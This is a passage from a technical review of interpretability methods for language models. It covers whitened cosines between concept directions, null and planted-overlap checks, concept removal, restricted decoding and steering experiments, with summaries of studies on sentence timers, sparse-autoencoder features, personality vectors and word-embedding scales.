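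Null directions also need the same whitening. After each shuffle, the researcher should multiply the re-estimated direction by the same W, or estimate W again if it came from the same labelled inputs. The isotropic null isn't a safe shortcut, because errors in the covariance leave the whitened activations uneven. Whatever the model, when at most d + 1 inputs are whitened by their own total covariance, the real cosine is exactly zero if the labels are balanced and independent, while cosines from shuffled labels have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.05 for 400 inputs. A real overlap smaller than almost every shuffled one is therefore a sign that the whitening has failed, not that the concepts are unusually well separated.

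The matched-spectrum covariances from *Concepts Whisper* can serve as a second null. Their eigenvectors are random, so whitening with them treats all directions alike on average and, in a high-dimensional space, tends to give a cosine close to the raw one. If whitening with the real covariance gives a clearly different cosine, the difference comes from the directions in which the activations vary, not just from how unequal the variances are.

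The last check is to plant an overlap of known size and see whether the method recovers it:

1. Generate normally distributed activations from a known covariance, with variances as uneven as those in the real network.
2. Give each one two labels at random, so that the labels are balanced and independent.
3. Add a vector uA to the activations with the first label and a vector uB to those with the second.
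4. Run the complete analysis, with the same numbers of inputs and the same ridge as in the real study, and compare the result with the true whitened cosine of uA and uB.
5. Repeat with new activations and labels to measure the spread.

The planted vectors should be about as long as the real mean differences, because the error from total covariance grows with the size of the effect. A useful test also includes a pair like Case A, for which the method should return a cosine near zero, and a pair like Case C, whose raw cosine is zero. A method that always returns values near zero will pass with Case A but fail with Cases B and C. A simulation with 600 inputs, 3,584 coordinates and a ridge of 0.001 would show how closely the whitened cosines in the study of reasoning and safety can track a true overlap.

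## Testing whether the overlap has consequences for decoding and steering

A researcher can test whether an overlap affects decoding or steering by removing one concept's direction and retraining the other's probe, decoding one concept from the other's direction alone, or adding one direction and measuring the other concept. These tests are needed even when the whitened cosine is accurate, because concepts that share part of a direction can still be easy to read separately, and later layers can make concepts with orthogonal directions affect each other.

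### Removing one direction and retraining the other probe

We can remove concept A by subtracting each activation's component along δA, and then train a new probe for B on what is left. If A has more than two values, its class averages can differ along several directions. We then replace each activation h with (I − P)h, where P projects onto the subspace those directions span.

The loss depends on the whitened cosine c. After removal, activations no longer vary along δA, so the new probe can do no better than the best probe whose weights satisfy wᵀδA = 0. In whitened coordinates, these weights are perpendicular to WδA, so the part of WδB along WδA no longer helps separate B's classes. If B's class averages were D standard deviations apart after whitening, the separation available to the new probe is D√(1 − c²).

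In Case B, where c is 0.69, removing δA lowers the accuracy of the best probe for B from 96% to 90% if A is held constant, and from 92% to 90% if A varies independently. A small loss is therefore compatible with a large overlap. It means that B can be read without A's direction, though that direction may still contain information about B.

Orthogonal removal subtracts each activation's component along δA. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) instead whitens the activations, projects out the concept and undoes the whitening, which changes the activations as little as possible. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections remove the same directions, probes retrained without a penalty make identical predictions. The choice of projection matters if the probe has a penalty or isn't retrained. In Case C, a retrained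 probe for B is 91% accurate after either kind of removal. The original probe Σ⁻¹δB is also 91% accurate after whitened removal, but only 70% accurate after orthogonal removal, which copies noise from axis 1 onto axis 4. A language model's later layers aren't retrained either, so the choice also matters when a researcher removes a concept and lets the model keep running.

The test also needs one dataset for estimating the direction and another for judging its removal. *LEACE* proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Removing the differences between class averages makes the averages equal in the sample used to estimate them, so a linear probe for A will fail on that sample whatever the network represents.

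### Decoding one concept from the other's direction

Restricted decoding is the opposite of the removal test. The researcher keeps only the component of each activation along δA and trains a probe for B on that single number. The table gives the probe's accuracy in the running example, with A held constant.

| | All coordinates | δA removed | δA only | δA only, after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
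| Case A | 84% | 84% | 56% | 51% |
| Case B | 96% | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Case C | 96% | 91% | 50% | 89% |

In Case B, A's direction alone is enough to decode B with 89% accuracy, but removing that direction makes B only slightly harder to decode. The information is redundant, so someone who ran only the removal test would conclude that the concepts hardly overlap. In Case C, the overlap shows up in restricted decoding only after whitening.

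This test needs a control direction estimated from shuffled labels, which will also decode B to some extent if B affects the high-variance axes.

### Adding one direction and measuring the other concept

The cross-talk formula already gives the change in B's probe score from adding δA at the same layer, so running the model adds no information. A steering experiment becomes informative when the researcher measures B at a later layer or in the model's output.

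Adding almost any large enough vector is likely to change the output. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of steering for empathy, therefore requires a direction to move its own dimension more than it moves the other dimension, and more than random directions do, without making the text degenerate. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) asks for measurements of the response at several steering strengths, the effect on behaviours that should stay the same, and any general loss of capability. Random vectors should be chosen to change the activations by about as much as the concept direction does, and the sign-randomised directions of Luo and colleagues provide a stricter comparison. The researcher should also steer with B and measure A, since cross-talk from B to A can differ from cross-talk from A to B.

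### Two timers in ten language models

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) applied all three tests to the same pair of concepts. Zhang and Marin-Llobet wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics, a house and a field, every four. The two concepts are timers that count the sentences since the last language switch and since the last topic change. A model has to track these counts from context because the documents contain no labels or markers.

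Three and four have no common factor, so each combination of positions in the two cycles occurs once in every 12 consecutive sentences. The starting points vary randomly between documents. After dropping the topic timer's fourth value, Zhang and Marin-Llobet had nine equally common combinations of the values 0, 1 and 2. Neither timer's value predicts the other's, so correlation between the labels can't explain an overlap.

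The main dataset has 100 documents of 48 sentences. Each sentence is represented by the activation at its last token in the model's middle layer, after subtracting the document's average and any linear or quadratic trend with position. The activations were reduced to 100 coordinates. Each timer's plane was estimated from its three class averages in one group of documents, and the probes were trained on a second group and tested on a third. The groups exchanged roles over 36 splits per model. The test data weren't completely independent, because the averages and trends were subtracted using all the documents before the split, and every group used the same 32 sentences.

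The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over ten models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Chance is 0.333, and the percentages are the share of above-chance accuracy lost.

| | Intact | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language timer | 0.897 | 0.426 (84%) | 0.888 (1.6%) |
| Topic timer | 0.486 | 0.399 (57%) | 0.481 (2.8%) |

Removing a timer's own plane reduced accuracy far more in every model. Accuracy stayed above chance because Zhang and Marin-Llobet estimated the plane and trained the probe on different documents. When they used the same documents for both, accuracy fell to 0.332 and 0.334, as the theorem predicts.

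The estimate of the topic plane is less reliable than that of the language plane. In five Qwen3 models, topic planes estimated from two halves of the data were 41° to 59° apart, compared with 17° to 27° for language planes. If the estimated topic plane misses part of the true one, removing it may understate how much the language timer depends on the topic timer's directions.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet checked how sensitive the test was by moving part of one timer's signal into the other timer's plane and running the test again. The losses below are in percentage points.

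| Share of signal moved | Intact accuracy above chance | Loss from removing the other plane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The test clearly detects a large planted overlap, but moving a quarter of the signal reduces above-chance accuracy by only about a tenth. With nothing moved, the loss is 3.7%, so the observed losses of 1.6% and 2.8% look like those for separate signals. The test is too coarse to rule out a small shared part.

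The separation was weaker in other conditions. In four models tested with 51 timer values instead of three, removing the other timer's plane reduced the decoding signal by 4.9%, compared with 0.8% for a random subspace. In human-written conversations, where one timer counted utterances since a common type of remark and the other counted utterances since an emotional one, removing the other timer's plane caused 12.6% as much damage as removing a timer's own plane.

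### An informative direction that whitening plays down

Although removing one plane hardly affects the other timer, the planes aren't at right angles. The smaller principal angle between two planes is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. It averaged 53.9° (cosine 0.59) for the two timers' planes and 79.7° (cosine 0.18) for unrelated planes in the same 100 coordinates.

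Each plane also contains some information about the other timer. The language timer could be decoded at 0.440 above chance from its own plane and 0.166 above chance from the topic plane. The topic timer could be decoded at 0.107 above chance from its own plane and 0.043 from the language plane. But the language timer could also be decoded from planes estimated from shuffled labels, at an average of 0.111 above chance, so about two thirds of its apparent cross-decoding requires no information about the topic timer. In one model, SmolLM2, the language timer was easier to decode from the shuffled plane than from the topic plane.

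Whitening by the within-class variation moved the angle into the range for unrelated planes and reduced cross-decoding. Given the reasoning so far, a researcher might conclude that the overlap is a covariance artefact and test no further.

The strongest evidence against this in Zhang and Marin-Llobet's study comes from the direction in which the two planes are most closely aligned. Its variance was 5.1 times that of a random direction, so whitening reduces its influence. Yet this direction alone decoded the language timer at 0.206 above chance, about 47% of the figure for the whole language plane. Removing it increased the angle between the remaining directions from 54.8° to 78.3°. Most of the overlap therefore lies along a single direction that has high variance and also carries a lot of information about the timer.

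A small change to Case A gives the same pattern. Suppose both concepts really shift axis 1 by 10, or one standard deviation, so that δA = (10, 2, 0, 0) and δB = (10, 0, 2, 0). The raw cosine is 0.96 and the whitened cosine is 0.2. The best probe for B is 87% accurate, and still 86% accurate after δA is removed. A probe that uses only axis 1 is 69% accurate, about half the best probe's gain over chance. The low whitened cosine correctly shows that good probes for A and B can be nearly independent, but it doesn't show that the shared axis carries no information about the concepts.

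The shared direction may represent the time since anything changed. In a further experiment on four models, Zhang and Marin-Llobet built timers for six kinds of event, including language switches, speaker tags and punctuation. A single plane fitted to all six recovered 78.5% of the decoding signal available from the separate planes. Directions specific to one event still carried more information than random ones in all 24 combinations of model and event. If the models have both a general timer and specific ones, some of the variation that whitening treats as noise for the language timer may come from the same direction tracking other events.

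Even when an overlap comes from uneven variance and disappears after whitening, the shared direction can carry information about the concepts. To test whether it does, a researcher can try to decode each concept from that direction alone, using new data and a shuffled-label control.

### Moving the timers without changing the output

Zhang and Marin-Llobet first tested steering with the probes, moving activations from one timer value towards another by adding the difference between the class averages. A full step produced the intended decoded value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% for random steps of the same length. A half step changed the target timer's decoded value in 47.6% of cases and left the other timer's unchanged in 93.2%.

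They then tested whether the timers affected the text that a model predicts next. If a document has switched language every three sentences, a switch is due after the third, but in a document with a four-sentence cycle it isn't. In all ten models, the schedule changed the log odds of a language switch by between 1.78 and 4.14, beyond any effect of the time since the last switch.

Moving the decoded language timer from 1 to 2 had almost no effect on these predictions. The average change in log odds was 0.005, compared with 0.009 for a topic-timer step of the same length. The language step had the larger effect in only five of the ten models. A random step changed the log odds by −0.015 on average.

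The models may still use their timers despite this result. The experiment tested only one change of value, at one token in one layer, and later layers can still attend to earlier sentences and recompute the count. The schedule effect also depends on the length of the cycle, which the timer step doesn't change. But the result does show that a change in probe scores can't be treated as evidence of control over the output.

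### Separate features with overlapping effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that detect separate concepts also steer them separately. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science), and trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In some of the training sets for the autoencoders and probes, they made two concept values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, co-occur more often, with correlations of up to 1. They used the same language models throughout, so the correlations in the models' own training text did not vary.

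Most features responded to only one concept, although most concepts were spread over several features. Linear probes performed about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5. The concepts were well separated by these measures.

To test steering, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation and measured the scores of probes at the model's final layer. They define selectivity as the change in the target's score divided by the sum of the changes in the scores for all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoder types. The denominator adds seven to nine changes, so a typical off-target score moved roughly 15% to 50% as much as the target's.

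Raising the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six combinations of model and autoencoder. Co-occurring labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the off-target effects.

Mueller and colleagues nevertheless found that steering with two features together produced nearly the sum of the changes from steering with each alone, with R² between 0.98 and 1. Additive effects don't have to be selective. If adding δA raises B's score by 9 and adding δB raises it by 13, adding both can raise it by exactly 22 while A still has a large effect on B. The same caution applies to the timers, where separate contributions from each timer predicted 81.0% of the variation among the nine combined averages in new documents.

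One possible cause is the distinction between patterns and filters. A sparse autoencoder uses one set of weights to detect a feature and another vector to write it back into the activation. A feature's correlation with a concept measures what the weights detect, while steering adds the vector. A feature that detects only sentiment can therefore still affect tense when used for steering.

### Personality directions after orthogonalisation

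Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, removed the overlap between directions and then measured behaviour. They estimated directions for the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B and orthogonalised them in several ways. The strictest symmetric method, which treats all five directions alike, reduced every cosine between them in Llama to less than 0.00000001. They steered each model towards and away from each trait, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5.

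The off-target effects hardly changed after orthogonalisation. In Llama, steering with the original openness vector produced a difference of 3.1 points in openness and −3.5 in neuroticism. With the orthogonal vector, the differences were 2.9 and −3.0. Averaged over the five traits, the largest off-target effect was as large as the target effect before orthogonalisation and 91% as large afterwards. Fluency was lower than in the group's earlier study without orthogonalisation. For openness, it fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering upwards and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering downwards.

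This contradicts the view, described by Braun, that orthogonal features can be changed independently. But zero cosine between these steering vectors is a weaker condition than it appears, for three reasons.

Symmetric orthogonalisation makes two vectors orthogonal to each other, but each still overlaps with the other's original direction. Two directions with a cosine of 0.69 are 46° apart, and the method turns each by 22° to bring them 90° apart. The new vector for A is then 68° from the original direction for B, with a cosine of 0.37. Its cosine with its own original direction is 0.93, in line with the 0.83 to 0.94 of the original signal that Bhandari and colleagues report keeping. If the model still reads B along its original direction, a good deal of cross-talk will remain.

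The method also ignores the covariance of the activations. In Case C, δA and δB are already orthogonal, but adding δA changes the score of the Σ⁻¹δB probe 68% as much as adding δB does. To leave a probe's score unchanged, a steering vector has to be orthogonal to that probe's weights rather than to the other steering vector.

Finally, Bhandari and colleagues combined directions from different layers into one vector per trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that most concept directions rotate from layer to layer, while the relations between concepts persist. It recommends comparing two directions at the same layer, because averaging each across layers can destroy the relationship between them. A zero cosine between the combined trait vectors therefore doesn't guarantee a zero cosine at the steered layer.

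The scores may overstate the remaining interference. Many of the observed differences were about 3 points, close to the maximum of 4 that the judge's scale allows, and moderate and strong effects can receive similar scores near the end of a scale. The judge may also give related scores to traits that people associate with each other. Neither possibility alone explains effects this large, but weaker steering and a second judge would help distinguish them from interference inside the model.

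### Off-target effects that follow the cosine

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found a much closer connection between geometry and behaviour. They studied the vectors that represent words at a model's input. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, they averaged the vector differences within ten pairs of opposites. They then moved a word's vector along one scale by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked the model about the word on the other scales. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and tested whether the model became more likely to call winter kind than cruel.

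In Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the off-target effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. The average effect for the most closely aligned pairs reached 10 percentage points in the smallest model. The relationship was similar but somewhat weaker in Llama and Qwen models.

The cosines also matched human associations, with a correlation of 0.76 between them and the corresponding correlations in a survey of 1,750 people. Whitening the vectors by their covariance over the vocabulary reduced the agreement between the models' word ratings and the survey ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that whitening removed meaningful relations. This is consistent with the shared direction in the timer study, although whitening by the vocabulary covariance, which is a total covariance, removes more of a real overlap than whitening by a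 within-class covariance would.

### Why the results conflict

The studies changed and measured different things.

| Study | Measure of separation | Change made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Marin-Llobet | Removal of each timer's plane | Middle-layer activation of one token | Probes at the same layer; next-sentence probabilities |
| Mueller and colleagues | Features' correlations with labels | One autoencoder feature | Probes at the final layer |
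| Bhandari and colleagues | Raw cosine, forced to zero | Orthogonalised steering vector | Judge's ratings of generated answers |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Raw cosine, left as found | Input vector of one word | Probability of one word against its opposite |

Much of the conflict between the word-vector and personality studies arises because one measured cosines and the other altered them. Kozlowski and colleagues compared directions as they found them, so a high cosine identified scales that are related in the model. Bhandari and colleagues lowered the cosine between steering vectors without changing the model, so any association between openness and agreeableness in the model would remain.

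How the outcome is measured also matters. The word-vector study had the model answer a question by choosing between two words, and averaged the results over hundreds of words. A trend across many pairs of scales can be strong even if the cosine predicts individual pairs poorly, as it did for the Nervous and Careless vectors in PERSONA. Personality ratings depend on whole generated answers, where an early change in tone can affect everything that follows.

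Steering strength may explain some of the rest. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that the probability of a steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. Concepts nearly orthogonal to the steering vector may stay unchanged, while entangled ones can shift. So a relationship that is proportional at the strength used for word vectors may not stay proportional under stronger steering.

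If the remaining cosine of 0.37 fully explained the remaining interference in the personality study, interference should have fallen by roughly 40% for a pair that started at 0.69. In Llama, the ratio of the largest off-target effect to the target effect fell by only 9%. The saturated scale may hide part of the improvement, but interactions in later layers are another likely cause of the remaining interference.

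### Later layers can mix separate concepts

Suppose that A moves activations by (0, 2, 0, 0) and B moves them by (0, 0, 2, 0) in the running example's network. Their raw and whitened cosines are zero, and removing either direction has no effect on the best probe for the other concept. Now suppose that a later layer computes

y = x₃ + 0.8x₂,

where x₂ and x₃ are the activation's second and third coordinates, and the model uses y to decide how strongly to express B. Adding δB raises y by 2, and adding δA raises it by 1.6. Steering with A therefore affects B's expression 80% as much as steering with B does, although the two concepts are completely separate at the measured layer.

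If the later layers act as a matrix M and the output depends on rᵀMx, adding δA to the activation x changes the output by rᵀMδA. Cosines, whitening and probes at the earlier layer provide no information about M or r. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proves that with orthogonal steering directions, a researcher can set each concept's coordinate separately and in any order. This guarantee applies only to the steered activation, not to the output.

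A direction that probes read easily can also have little effect on later layers, so changing it barely changes the output, as with the timers. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes directions that discriminate between inputs from directions that steer outputs, and a model can have one kind for a concept without the other. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output, so steering with them had no effect.

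A direction that decodes a concept well therefore won't reliably control it. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe in Llama-3.1-70B separated two types of heading perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Steering with the probe's weights to suppress tool use left average use at 1.235, compared with 0.235 when steering with the mean difference. Dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by its spread brought no improvement. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question.

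Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun compared 36 datasets, each with its own mean-difference vector, while the tool-use experiment compared several vectors for one concept. Separation may help predict which behaviours respond to steering without showing which vector to use.

Mixing in later layers can be nonlinear. Suppose instead that the output depends on max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 3), and that both coordinates are 0 when neither concept is present. Adding δA or δB alone leaves this at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. An experiment that steers with A only on inputs without B would find no interference. To detect it, a researcher has to steer with A on inputs with and without B, and measure the output in both cases.
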